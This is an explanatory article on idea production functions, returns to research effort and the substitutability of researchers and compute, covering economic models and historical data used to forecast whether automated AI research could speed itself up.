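# Historical returns to research and the substitutability of research inputs as evidence for forecasts of AI-driven progress

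## The idea production function and the elasticity of substitution

An idea production function is an equation that relates the rate of technical progress to research effort and the current level of technology. Economists developed the modern versions in the 1990s to explain why living standards keep rising. The elasticity of substitution is an older measure of how easily a producer can replace one input, such as labour, with another, such as machinery. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) use both to estimate how much faster research would go if, for example, a company could increase the number of capable researchers a hundredfold by running more copies of AI software.

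No laboratory has run that experiment, though the first steps towards it are visible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research computing power devoted to running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. This is far from equivalent to having a hundred times as many researchers, since the share may have started close to zero.

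The same change has happened before, more slowly, in countries and industries that multiplied their research staff over decades, and the results were recorded. Applying that record to AI requires an assumption, which Cunningham and colleagues make explicitly. They combine human researchers, AI researchers and computing power into a single quantity of research effort, and assume that a unit of effort has the same effect on progress whatever it consists of. If that is right, data on people can be used in place of data on software.

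### The Jones equation

Most of this work starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of ways to fit it to data, write it as

(1/A)(dA/dt) = theta × A^(−beta) × I^lambda

The left-hand side is the proportional growth rate of A, the level of technology. In this literature, an idea is a set of instructions. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, gives the examples of a recipe for a new antibiotic and the discovery of oral rehydration therapy, which uses water with the right proportions of salts and sugar to save children with diarrhoea from dying of dehydration. Any number of people can follow the same instructions at once, so output per person depends on the total stock of ideas, not ideas per person.

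Nobody can count that stock directly. For a whole economy, economists usually use total factor productivity (TFP) as the measure of A. TFP growth is the part of output growth that growth in measured capital and labour does not explain. For AI, A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute (computing power used for training) a model needs to reach a given level of performance. In a simple version from Cunningham and colleagues, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700-fold on that measure.

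I is total research input, which might be a count of researchers, research spending divided by researchers' wages, or, in AI, some mixture of people and computers. Theta is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent lambda measures how much progress increases when more researchers work at the same time. If lambda is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles that year's progress. Progress rises by a factor of only about 1.4 if lambda is 0.5, because some researchers duplicate each other's work, as when several firms race for one patent.

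Beta measures how much harder proportional progress becomes as the level of technology, A, rises. If beta is 1, doubling A halves the growth rate that a given team can achieve, and if beta is 3, it cuts that rate to an eighth. A negative beta would mean that proportional progress gets easier as A rises.

Many papers write the same equation for dA/dt instead of the growth rate, with A raised to the power phi = 1 − beta. If beta is between 0 and 1, phi is positive and past discoveries help today's researchers, so the absolute increase in A that a given team produces each year gets larger. But that increase grows more slowly than A, so the percentage gain shrinks. The absolute increase shrinks too only if beta exceeds 1.

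### A constant number of researchers

Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) had already modeled growth as the result of deliberate research. Its equation for new designs is the special case with beta = 0 and lambda = 1. The level of technology then drops out of the right-hand side, and the growth rate is proportional to the research input, which Romer measured as the education and training of the people doing research. A fixed research staff that raises A by 2% this year will raise it by 2% in every later year, and doubling the staff would permanently double the growth rate.

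Romer acknowledged that "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result of the model". He noted that if each researcher's productivity failed to keep pace with A, people would gradually leave research and growth would slow. He considered it an empirical question, which theory could not settle, whether research opportunities are petering out. He chose the linear form partly for convenience and partly because he saw no sign of petering out in recent history.

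In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Jones (1995) objected that if growth were proportional to research input, a growing research workforce would bring ever faster growth, which the records of industrialised economies did not show. He proposed a modified version of Romer's model in which beta is above 0. Economists call this case semi-endogenous because growth still comes from research inside the model, but its long-run rate depends on something outside it, chiefly population growth.

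With beta above 0, a constant number of researchers keeps raising A, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. Solving the equation with I held fixed shows that A^beta rises by the same amount every year. If beta = 1 and A initially grows at 2% a year, A rises in a straight line and doubles after 50 years, by which time it is growing at 1% a year. If beta = 3, with the same initial growth rate, the rate halves in about 17 years, when A is only 26% above its starting level.

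Maintaining the growth rate therefore requires a research workforce that keeps growing. In *Growth*, a short review of the competing models, Jones (1998) sets lambda to 1 and finds that long-run growth in A equals population growth divided by beta. A government that moves a larger share of its people into research raises the growth rate temporarily and the level of income permanently.

That review also covers a third family of models, which explains the same history without positive beta. In these models the number of products grows at the same rate as the population, so the number of researchers per product line stays the same and growth is constant even though the total research workforce expands. Jones objects that this result requires the two rates to match exactly. If product lines multiply more slowly than people, growth accelerates as in Romer's model, and if they multiply faster,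 each line has fewer researchers and long-run growth again depends on population. AI forecasters have mostly used the semi-endogenous equation.

### Returns to research effort

The two exponents combine into one number, r = lambda / beta, the returns to research effort. It has a convenient property. Suppose that research input and technology each grow at a constant rate, a state that economists call a balanced growth path. The left-hand side of the Jones equation is then constant, so the right-hand side must be constant as well: the drag from rising A exactly offsets the push from rising I. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives

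lambda × (growth rate of I) = beta × (growth rate of A)

and therefore

r = lambda / beta = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of I)

Dividing the growth rate of TFP by that of research input gives an estimate of r. Erdil and colleagues do this for the United States, using series that Nicholas Bloom and colleagues published in 2020. From 1948 to 2014, TFP grew by an average of 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15%, so r is 1.41 / 5.15, or about 0.27. Over the period, research input grew nearly thirtyfold and TFP about 2.5-fold. Each doubling of research input went with a rise of about 21% in TFP.

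The ratio cannot separate lambda from beta. A lambda of 1 with a beta of 3.65 fits the American averages, and so does a lambda of 0.5 with a beta of 1.83. For slow historical growth the difference hardly matters, but for a sudden hundredfold jump it matters a good deal. Suppose total research input in the American case leapt to 100 times its level and stayed there:

| | lambda = 1, beta = 3.65 | lambda = 0.5, beta = 1.83 |
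|---|---|---|
| TFP growth rate just after the jump | 141% a year | 14% a year |
| After one year | 23% a year | 11% a year |
| After ten years | 2.7% a year | 3.9% a year |
| TFP level after ten years (start = 1) | 3.0 | 2.0 |

If research input later resumed its old 5.15% growth, TFP in both columns would end up about 3.5 times as high as it would have been without the jump. So r determines the size of the eventual gain, and lambda determines how soon it arrives. These illustrations use economy-wide averages, and AI research may have a different r. They also leave out the possibility that researchers that are software may themselves improve as A rises. For that feedback loop, r = 1 is the dividing line.

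The accuracy of the growth-ratio method also depends on lambda, because real economies are never exactly on a balanced growth path. Erdil and colleagues show that the ratio still comes close to the true r when research input only rises and lambda is large, but that it can mislead when lambda is small. This is because, after a disturbance, the growth rate of A returns to its balanced value at a speed of roughly lambda times the growth rate of I. At American growth rates, the timescale is about 19 years if lambda is 1, but nearly a century if lambda is 0.2, which is longer than the series itself.

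### Researchers and computers as inputs

A hundredfold rise in researchers raises I a hundredfold only if research requires nothing else. AI researchers also need experimental compute to test their ideas for better ways to train models. This is the computing power that a laboratory uses for research runs, as opposed to final training or serving users. How much the extra researchers achieve without extra compute depends on how far one input can replace the other.

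Romer, writing about capital goods, gave everyday examples of both extremes: trucks and trains are close substitutes, while computers and communications networks are complements, each worth more when there is more of the other. To put a number on the difference, economists commonly use a CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution. For researchers L and experimental compute E it reads

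I = ( a × L^rho + (1 − a) × E^rho )^(1/rho)

where a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on researchers and rho sets how replaceable the inputs are. The elasticity of substitution, sigma, equals 1 / (1 − rho).

If computing becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to researchers, a laboratory that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to researchers by sigma per cent. If sigma is above 1, the inputs are substitutes and the laboratory buys enough extra compute to raise compute's share of the budget, whereas if sigma is below 1, they are complements and compute's share falls. Economists can therefore estimate sigma from records of prices and spending.

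At sigma = infinity, the inputs are perfect substitutes and I is a weighted sum of the two, so a laboratory would buy only the input that gave more research per dollar. Sigma = 1 gives the Cobb-Douglas function, I = L^a × E^(1 − a), in which each input's share of the budget stays the same whatever the inputs cost. At sigma = 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions. If each researcher needs one workstation, for example, 99 additional researchers without workstations add nothing. The next table shows the effect of increasing researchers from one unit to 100 while compute stays at one unit, with a = 0.5.

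| sigma | rho | Research input I rises to | Gain in I from a further 1% more researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinity (perfect substitutes) | 1 | 50.5 times | 0.99% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 30 times | 0.91% |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 0 | 10 times | 0.50% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.98 times | 0.01% |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | −infinity | no rise | none |

With sigma at 0.5, even an infinite number of researchers could at most double I. Any sigma below 1 implies such a ceiling, but the ceiling can be too high to matter. At sigma = 0.9, it is 512 times the starting value of I. Knowing that compute and researchers are complements is therefore of limited use without knowing how strongly they complement each other.

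### Spending shares

Economists can infer part of the answer from a laboratory's budget. Suppose a laboratory spends $60 million on researchers and $40 million on compute, takes both prices as given, and has chosen the mix that produces its research at the lowest cost. The last dollar spent on each must then add the same amount to research input, I, or the laboratory would move money from one to the other. Suppose also that research input has constant returns to scale, so that 1% more of both, at a cost of $1 million, yields 1% more I. An extra 1% of researchers alone costs $0.6 million and, at the same yield per dollar, adds 0.6% to I. The elasticity of research input to researchers, meaning the percentage gain in I from 1% more researchers, is therefore 0.6, which equals their share of spending.

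Cunningham and colleagues give the general proof. They point out that assuming constant returns loses no generality, because I is an index that nobody observes directly and lambda can capture any diminishing returns to its overall size. The assumption of cost minimisation is more serious, because if a laboratory chooses its inputs badly, its budget reflects only what its managers believe about the value of each input.

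Under this rule, the growth rate of I can be measured as the average of its components' growth rates, weighted by their shares of spending. If the laboratory above expands its research staff by 10% a year and its compute by 30%, its research input grows by 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 30, or 18% a year.

A spending share applies only to the current mix of inputs, however. Every row of the table above begins with researchers at half of the budget and an elasticity of 0.5 (with fixed proportions there is no separate elasticity, but a cost-minimising laboratory's budget looks the same). After the hundredfold increase, the elasticities range from 0.99 to zero. Since the rows start with the same budget shares, sigma cannot be estimated from one year's accounts. Estimating it requires observing how the mix changes as prices change.

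Forecasts of AI-driven research therefore need a value of r for AI algorithms and a value of sigma between researchers, human or artificial, and experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that anyone understands AI systems well enough to write down the function that combines these inputs, and would prefer to measure directly how much research effort rises when AI capabilities improve. That measurement would be enough for the present, but they accept that the response may weaken as compute or human judgement becomes the scarce input, and projecting how fast it weakens still requires a value of sigma.

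The estimates of r and sigma also depend on each other, because the accuracy of r depends on how research input is measured. If algorithmic efficiency in the example laboratory grew by 9% a year, r would be 0.5, but an analyst who counted only researchers and left out the growth in compute would estimate it at 0.9.

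## Theory: when automated research would speed itself up

When beta is above 0, a fixed team of human researchers makes slower and slower proportional progress. AI researchers are software, so a laboratory that improves its software may get more research out of the same chips. Economists have built several models of when that gain would outweigh the slowdown.

### Full automation

In the simplest model, AI systems do all of the research on a fixed stock of chips. Better algorithms turn directly into more research labour: when A doubles, the laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers. Research input I is then proportional to A, and the Jones equation becomes

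(1/A)(dA/dt) = constant × A^(lambda − beta)

If lambda is greater than beta, so that r exceeds 1, the growth rate rises as A rises. If r equals 1, the growth rate is constant. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls, although A keeps rising.

Integrating the equation shows that each doubling of A takes 2^(beta − lambda) times as long as the one before. The table compares two cases in which the first doubling takes a year.

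| | lambda = 0.6, beta = 0.5 | lambda = 0.6, beta = 0.857 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Length of each doubling, relative to the last | 93% | 120% |
| Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold rise) | 7.5 years | 25 years |
| Growth rate after ten doublings, relative to the start | 2 times | 0.17 times |
| Time for an unlimited number of doublings | 15 years | infinite |

With r at 1.2, the doubling times shrink fast enough that their sum is finite, so A would become infinite about 15 years after the start. That is physically impossible, so the exponents would have to change before then. The acceleration would be gentle for a long time, since the growth rate would take seven and a half years to double.

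How fast growth accelerates depends on the gap between lambda and beta as well as on their ratio. A lambda of 0.3 with a beta of 0.25 also gives an r of 1.2, but each doubling takes 97% as long as the last, and all the doublings together take 29 years. Duplication among researchers working at the same time can therefore postpone an explosion without preventing it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, raises the same possibility in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

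The article also explains how forecasters usually apply the condition. If algorithms have improved faster than the research inputs that produced them have grown, r exceeds 1, and full automation would set off the acceleration. The American economy's r of 0.27 would be far too low for that.

Full automation therefore does not guarantee acceleration. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion, but Cunningham and colleagues object that diminishing returns can prevent one, as happens in the right-hand column.

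The model assumes that research labour rises one for one with A. This is doubtful because forecasters usually measure A by the compute needed to train an AI system, whereas the number of automated researchers depends on the compute needed to run one. An algorithm that halves training compute does not by itself reduce the compute needed to run the trained system.

The model also assumes that quantity can replace quality. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that, under this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

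### Tasks that remain human

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones examined partial automation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) by dividing the production of goods and ideas into tasks and letting machines take over some of them. According to the summary in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), they found that AI could in principle replace people in generating ideas and bring about unlimited growth, but that whatever is hardest to improve holds growth back.

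When tasks are complements and machines make some of them cheap, the tasks that improve slowly take up a growing share of the total cost, a pattern known as the Baumol effect. According to Tadepalli, this is why Aghion, Jones and Jones emphasise full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

When sigma is below 1, the human tasks therefore cap research input. Near that cap, a laboratory with a fixed human staff has nearly constant research input, as a fixed research team would, and growth slows.

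According to Bazzichi and colleagues, Charles Jones stresses in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026) that "weak links" could prevent the acceleration that people expect from automating the production of goods and ideas. In related work with Christopher Tonetti, he models AI automating both kinds of production and finds that labour, which improves slowly, still restrains growth. This result requires an elasticity of substitution between tasks below 1.

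In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) works out how severe the restraint would be for a single laboratory or field. In his model, a laboratory has a fixed budget, takes wages and machine prices as given, and uses machines for a task only when they are cheaper than people. The effect of AI depends on the share of research tasks that machines can do, how productive machines are at those tasks, and sigma.

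For small improvements, the elasticity of progress to machine productivity again equals the share of research spending that goes to machines. About a third of research spending in American and OECD accounts goes on things other than labour, but much of that pays for buildings and materials that AI cannot replace. The elasticity also falls as machines improve, because the tasks that people do increasingly limit progress.

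Large accelerations need both wider automation and better machines. Benjamin Jones gives an example in which sigma is 0.5 and machines do half of all research tasks for a third of the budget. If machines took over every remaining task but were no better at the new tasks than at their existing ones, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If machines became infinitely productive and took over a quarter of the tasks that people now do, progress would be at most 4 times as fast. That limit would rise to 225 times if they took over nine-tenths of those tasks.

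His case for a low sigma is partly historical. His computer takes a minute to invert the matrix for one large regression, which would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. He also cites his 2019 work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which put sigma at about 0.5 in the median field. That estimate comes from differences between the people on research teams, so it is only indirect evidence about people and machines.

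The multiples apply at the moment AI improves, before a positive beta slows growth again. Benjamin Jones also takes AI's productivity as given, so the laboratory in his model cannot use its discoveries to build better AI. His model gives the size of a single boost to growth, but self-sustaining acceleration requires repeated boosts.

### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli adds the missing feedback and lets the share of tasks done by humans shrink as AI improves. He separates two effects of better AI. Efficiency is the amount of research that a unit of inference compute produces on tasks AI can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do.

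In his equations, effective compute, meaning the AI labour available from fixed chips, grows in proportion to A^eta. The share of tasks that only people can do shrinks in proportion to A^(−mu). Tasks are complements, and the numbers of people and chips stay constant. Growth then accelerates indefinitely only if both of these conditions hold:

efficiency: lambda × eta / beta > 1

capability: lambda × mu / ((1 − sigma) × beta) > 1

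When eta is 1, the efficiency condition is the familiar r > 1. The capability condition concerns the ceiling set by human tasks. If sigma is 0.5, halving the human-only share quadruples the ceiling, because the staff can put twice as many people on each remaining task and half as many tasks limit the rest. A laboratory that shrinks the human share at a steady and fast enough rate can therefore keep accelerating, even though the share never reaches zero. This weakens the conclusion that explosive growth requires full automation.

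Faster progress on one condition cannot make up for failure on the other. If only efficiency improves, AI labour grows on the automated tasks, but people must still do the rest. If only capability improves, the laboratory spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. Total research input then cannot exceed that of the human staff plus a fixed number of AI researchers, and growth slows as it would with any fixed number of researchers.

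Tadepalli estimates both ratios from recent data. He estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, based mainly on the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. He estimates that laboratory staff grows about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the logarithms of these two growth factors is 1.07.

For capability, he uses the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. He attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to compute. He assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer, and that the lengths of METR's tasks are representative of those in AI research. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of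 the remaining human work, and the capability ratio is 3.45.

The two central estimates satisfy both conditions, but their margins of error are wide, at 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. He is more confident that efficiency is the obstacle, since its ratio was lower in 80% of draws.

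Even that finding depends heavily on the assumption that task length is the only barrier to automation. Choosing which of several ideas to pursue may take an expert ten minutes, so the assumption implies that a model with a time horizon of several hours has already automated that choice.

The ratios may also be too high, because Tadepalli measures past research input by staff alone. Computing hardware has grown faster, by about 3.3-fold a year on an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Counting it as research input would raise the denominator of both ratios, and the ratio for efficiency is only slightly above the threshold for acceleration. Tadepalli acknowledges that his model leaves out training and experimental compute, so it cannot show whether a shortage of either would stop the acceleration.

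### Cheaper experiments

Now suppose AI does all the thinking but must still test its ideas with a fixed amount of experimental compute. If AI labour and experiments are complements and only the labour grows, research input again has a ceiling and progress slows. This is the usual reason for expecting limited compute to prevent a software intelligence explosion.

But better algorithms may reduce the cost of experiments too. Let K be inference compute, E experimental compute, and A_cog and A_exp the efficiency with which a laboratory uses each. Research input is then

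I = F(A_cog × K, A_exp × E)

where F is the CES function. If every improvement raises both efficiencies equally, so that both are equal to A, constant returns to scale mean that I = A × F(K, E). With hardware fixed, research input is proportional to A and the basic condition applies once more: growth accelerates if r exceeds 1. Sigma no longer matters, because both inputs grow together and neither has to replace the other.

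The two efficiencies could also improve at different rates. Suppose each follows its own Jones equation, with the same research input and lambda but different values of beta, both positive. Each then has its own r. If sigma is below 1, the slower technology eventually determines research input, so both values of r must exceed 1 for research to speed itself up. If sigma is above 1, the faster technology dominates, so only one value needs to exceed 1. If sigma equals 1, their average, weighted by each input's share of the budget, must exceed 1.

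For example, suppose that in the two columns of the earlier table, AI labour has an r of 1.2 and experiments have an r of 0.7. Growth eventually accelerates if sigma is above 1 and slows if sigma is below 1, though in the second case AI labour may make it accelerate at first if experiments start out plentiful. If sigma is exactly 1 and budget shares are equal, the average r is 0.95, which is slightly too low to sustain the growth rate.

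So low substitutability alone does not determine whether automated research would speed itself up. Much also depends on whether experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. They should if a laboratory is testing small changes to a model's design or data on a model of a given quality, because an algorithm that reaches this quality with half the compute allows twice as many tests.

However, most experiments involve training models, while automated researchers run on inference, and a new method may improve one much more than the other. Experiments are also often smaller than final training runs. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), as reported by Cunningham and colleagues, estimated that the efficiency of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small scales. Over five years, these rates compound to about 98-fold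 and 8-fold.

Since the same research effort produced both improvements, r for small-scale training would be only about 44% of its value at the frontier. An r of 1.2 for large models would mean an r of about 0.5 for small experiments, well short of the condition for research to speed itself up. These figures come from a period when laboratories kept adding compute, and even the faster rate might not last if hardware were fixed.

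If researchers can learn only from runs as large as the latest final training run, better algorithms don't let them run more experiments, because each run produces a better model but uses as many chips as before. A laboratory could avoid this by keeping the quality of its test models fixed and training them with less and less compute. That would work only while results from the older, smaller models still applied to new ones.

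However, if experiments shift from training models towards generating data with existing ones, they will also use inference, and the same improvements will make both experiments and AI researchers cheaper. The assumption that experiments get cheaper at the same rate as AI labour is therefore plausible for some research and clearly too generous for the rest.

### Several sectors at once

AI research also depends on chips, and chip designers can use AI. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive. In a separate economic loop, AI raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more research.

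The condition for acceleration involves a table, or matrix, of elasticities. Each entry gives the percentage increase in the yearly addition to one stock, such as software quality, from a 1% increase in another stock, such as hardware. Here is an invented example:

| Effect on yearly additions to: | 1% more software | 1% more hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Hardware | 0.4% | 0.5% |

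Neither sector would accelerate alone, because 1% more software raises additions to software by only 0.5%, and 1% more hardware does the same for additions to hardware. But the two can accelerate together. If software is 3% higher and hardware 2% higher, additions to software rise by 0.5 × 3 + 0.9 × 2, or 3.3%, and additions to hardware by 0.4 × 3 + 0.5 × 2, or 2.2%. Each increase is 1.1 times the increase in the corresponding stock, so both growth rates rise.

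This common multiple is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, and Davidson and colleagues show that growth accelerates when it exceeds 1. If 1% more software raised additions to hardware by only 0.1% instead of 0.4%, and hardware's effect on software stayed the same, the eigenvalue would fall to 0.8 and growth would slow. With a single stock and full automation, the matrix has one entry, 1 + lambda − beta, which exceeds 1 exactly when r does.

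In their simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity, meaning infinite output in finite time, within six years. The simulation assumes this automation, so it is not evidence that the automation will happen. They also find that the result holds despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough, which agrees with Tadepalli's capability condition.

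### Elasticities round a loop

All of these models specify how people, AI and computers combine to produce research. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by asking what happens after a small improvement. In their main loop, better algorithms raise AI capabilities, and more capable AI produces more research effort, which improves algorithms again. The strength of the loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Growth in A accelerates if

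r × (% rise in research effort from 1% more capability) × (% rise in capability from 1% higher A) > 1

In the fully automated model, the last two terms multiply to 1, so the condition reduces to r > 1. Today's AI does only part of the research. If r were 1.2 and a 1% rise in A raised research effort by 0.5%, the product would be 0.6 and progress would not sustain its own acceleration. If the same rise in A raised research effort by 0.9%, the product would be 1.08 and progress would sustain its own acceleration, even with people still doing some of the research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual feedback loop is still too weak for this but is getting stronger, though any of the elasticities could fall later.

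Where an improvement has several effects, their strengths add up. Cunningham and colleagues extend the condition to loops in which more capable AI brings in money for more compute and data. The money can come from a single company's revenue as well as from national output, so these loops already operate on a small scale. For simplicity, Cunningham and colleagues assume that a 1% rise in output raises investment in each of these inputs by 1%.

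### Narrow acceleration and temporary spurts

The loop requires AI to get better at improving algorithms, which may not make it better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which feed back into algorithmic research, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Only narrow capabilities enter the condition for acceleration in A.

Algorithmic efficiency could accelerate without broad capabilities if AI improved mainly at tasks whose answers a computer can easily check, such as making a program run faster. A shortage of data might then hold back skills that are harder to test. Broad capabilities would still accelerate if they kept responding to A as strongly as before, but not if that response weakened quickly enough. Cunningham and colleagues concede that this division is too sharp, since easily checked work includes much of mathematics and programming,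 which have economic value of their own.

Uneven progress within AI research can also end an acceleration. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI helps improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts total compute to 55% of its original level, so overall efficiency rises by a factor of 1.8. A further tenfold improvement raises the factor only to 1.98, and no improvement to that process can take it past 2. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates while the easy process improves and stalls when the other one accounts for most of the compute.

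A spurt can also end because a component reaches its own limit. If the low-level programs that control a chip already use 50% of its capacity, improving them can at most double their efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, such as in reducing the cost of inference, and less with new model designs, because laboratories must train a model to evaluate its design. If they are right, rapid gains from AI-assisted optimisation would be weak evidence that the acceleration will last.

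### Choosing what to research

In the models discussed so far, automation changes how much research gets done. Bazzichi and colleagues consider how it affects what firms choose to work on. In their model, innovation comes from combining existing ideas. Distant ideas are harder to combine than similar ones but lead to larger advances.

AI makes it easier to combine distant ideas, which encourages firms to be ambitious, but it also helps their competitors. A successful firm earns monopoly profits only until someone else makes the next innovation, and a radical advance gives rivals more opportunities to do so. If automation lets rivals replace successful firms quickly enough, firms may switch to smaller, safer projects.

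Annual growth in knowledge depends on the number and size of innovations. In the baseline simulation, firms start choosing less ambitious projects once AI does about 80% of research tasks, but knowledge growth keeps rising because innovations become more frequent. Growth slows only under an alternative set of parameters, in which distant combinations bring larger gains, create more openings for rivals, and attract more new firms. Under those parameters, ambition peaks when AI does about 25% of research tasks, and knowledge growth peaks at about 70%.

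Bazzichi and colleagues chose these parameters for illustration, so the percentages are not forecasts. They also set sigma between research tasks to 1, which rules out the bottlenecks in the other models, and take the level of automation as given. Firms retreat from ambitious projects only because they assume that distant combinations create more openings for rivals. Without that assumption, firms always become more ambitious as automation increases.

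## Time series for whole economies and industries

The American r of about 0.27 came from dividing one average growth rate by another. The series behind it come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared research effort with technical progress in the American economy and in several industries. They found that doubling the density of transistors on a computer chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Their 2017 working paper of the same title explains the method in detail, with slightly different figures for the economy as a whole.

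"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" tests whether a constant number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate, as in Romer's model. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of A, the level of technology, divided by research input. If Romer was right, research productivity stays constant. If 1,000 researchers once raised wheat yields by 2% a year and it now takes 4,000, research productivity has fallen by three-quarters.

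### Turning spending into researchers

Accounts usually record research spending, not how many people worked on a particular technology. Bloom and colleagues therefore divide spending by a wage to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. For the whole economy, they use national-accounts investment in intellectual property, which is mostly research and development but also includes software, music, books and films. The wage is the average income of men with at least four years of college.

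Dividing research spending by consumer prices rather than wages would bias the result. Wages rise as technology improves, so a laboratory with the same 100 people spends more every year, even after adjusting for inflation. Treating that spending as research input would show falling research productivity even in an economy that worked exactly as Romer assumed.

Using spending also gives less weight to less able researchers, provided that laboratories pay them less. It converts equipment into an equivalent number of researchers, so if a researcher earns $100,000, a $1 million machine counts as ten. When equipment gets cheaper relative to wages, as computing has, the measure understates how fast the amount of equipment grows.

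Bloom and colleagues set lambda to 1. They also tried 0.75, and research productivity still declined, but by less.

### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

For the whole economy, the measure of output is TFP growth, averaged by decade. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold and research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Most of that decline reflects the growth in research effort, because TFP growth fell by a factor of less than two.

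For chips, Bloom and colleagues assume that transistor density grew at a constant 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, or doubled every two years. They add up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers worldwide. For conglomerates, they use patents to estimate the share spent on semiconductors. Research effort rose 18-fold, and because they hold the growth rate constant, research productivity fell by the same factor.

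Other ways of counting the same industry's research give factors from 8 to 26. Counting Intel alone gives a factor of 347, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, and a narrow measure can grow very fast simply because it starts near zero.

Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. From 1969 to 2009, research on better seeds rose about 23-fold for corn and soybeans, 11-fold for cotton and 6-fold for wheat, and research productivity fell for all four crops. But adding research on crop protection, such as pesticides, reduces the increase for corn to about 5-fold. For cotton, this broader measure implies that research productivity rose 1.3% a year.

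In medicine, the number of new drugs approved each year showed little trend, while drug companies' research effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014. Bloom and colleagues also estimate the years of life saved by falling death rates from cancer and heart disease. They use the number of scientific publications as the research input because they could not divide research spending by disease. For cancer, the years of life saved per 100,000 people fell from more than 8 for each clinical trial publication in 1985 to just over one in 2006.

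The medical evidence is weaker than the evidence on chips because it measures research effort by counting publications, and scientists may publish more papers without doing more research. The result also depends on which publications are counted. Productivity in cancer research fell by a factor of 4.8 between 1975 and 2006 if only clinical trials count, but by a factor of only 1.2 if all publications do. Productivity rose until the mid-1980s before falling, so research in a field can become easier for a time.

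Finally, Bloom and colleagues examined publicly traded American firms that report research spending. They treated growth in sales, stock-market value, employment or sales per worker as a sign of new ideas. Among 469 firms they could follow across three decades, research effort rose 3.8-fold and research productivity, measured by sales growth, fell by a factor of 9.2. About 12% of these firms became more productive at research.

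Sales can grow or shrink for many reasons besides research, and young firms often grow quickly and then slow down. The main sample also leaves out decades in which a firm's sales shrank. When Bloom and colleagues included those decades by treating any growth below 1% as 1%, the decline was still 7.9-fold.

### Values of beta and r

When lambda is 1, research productivity in the Jones equation is proportional to A^(−beta). Beta is therefore the percentage fall in research productivity that accompanies a 1% rise in A. For chips, research productivity fell by 6.8% a year while density rose by 35%, so beta is 6.8 / 35, or about 0.2. The next table gives the 2017 estimates, with r calculated as 1 / beta.

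| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | beta | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy (TFP) | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.29 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | about 5 |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| Corn, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | −6.2% | 4.5 | 0.22 |
| Soybeans, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −7.3% | 6.3 | 0.16 |
| Soybeans, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | −4.4% | 3.8 | 0.26 |
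| Cotton, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −3.4% | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | +1.3% | −0.9 | none (beta is negative) |
| Wheat, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −6.1% | 6.8 | 0.15 |
| Wheat, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | −3.3% | 3.7 | 0.27 |
| Firms, by sales | three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Firms, by stock-market value | three decades | −9.2% | 0.9 | 1.1 |
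| Firms, by employment | three decades | −14.5% | 1.8 | 0.6 |
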